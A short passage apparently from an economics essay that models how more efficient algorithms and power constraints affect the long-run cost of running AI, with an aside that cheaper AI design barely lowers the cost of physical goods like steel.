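Better algorithms remove this floor, because the flat part of the cost per computation applies to fewer and fewer computations. *The Price of Progress* estimates that more efficient models and software lowered the cost of running AI at about k = 1.2. Even at a much lower rate, a = 0.5, an answer would cost about 0.14% of its original price after ten years, compared with 21% without better algorithms.

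Algorithms may be a weaker substitute when power is scarce. If expensive power stopped training runs from growing, training efficiency might improve at only 0.1 to 0.5 a year, the range suggested earlier. At the bottom of that range, the cost in the 80/20 example would still be 8% of its starting value after ten years. Developers might also struggle to make models cheaper to run if they could no longer train larger ones to distill.

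Better algorithms do little to lower the cost of physical goods that AI helps to design. If AI did all the engineering for a steel bridge for free, the buyer would still pay for the steel. According to Smil's figures, the energy needed to make a ton of steel fell by only about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010.
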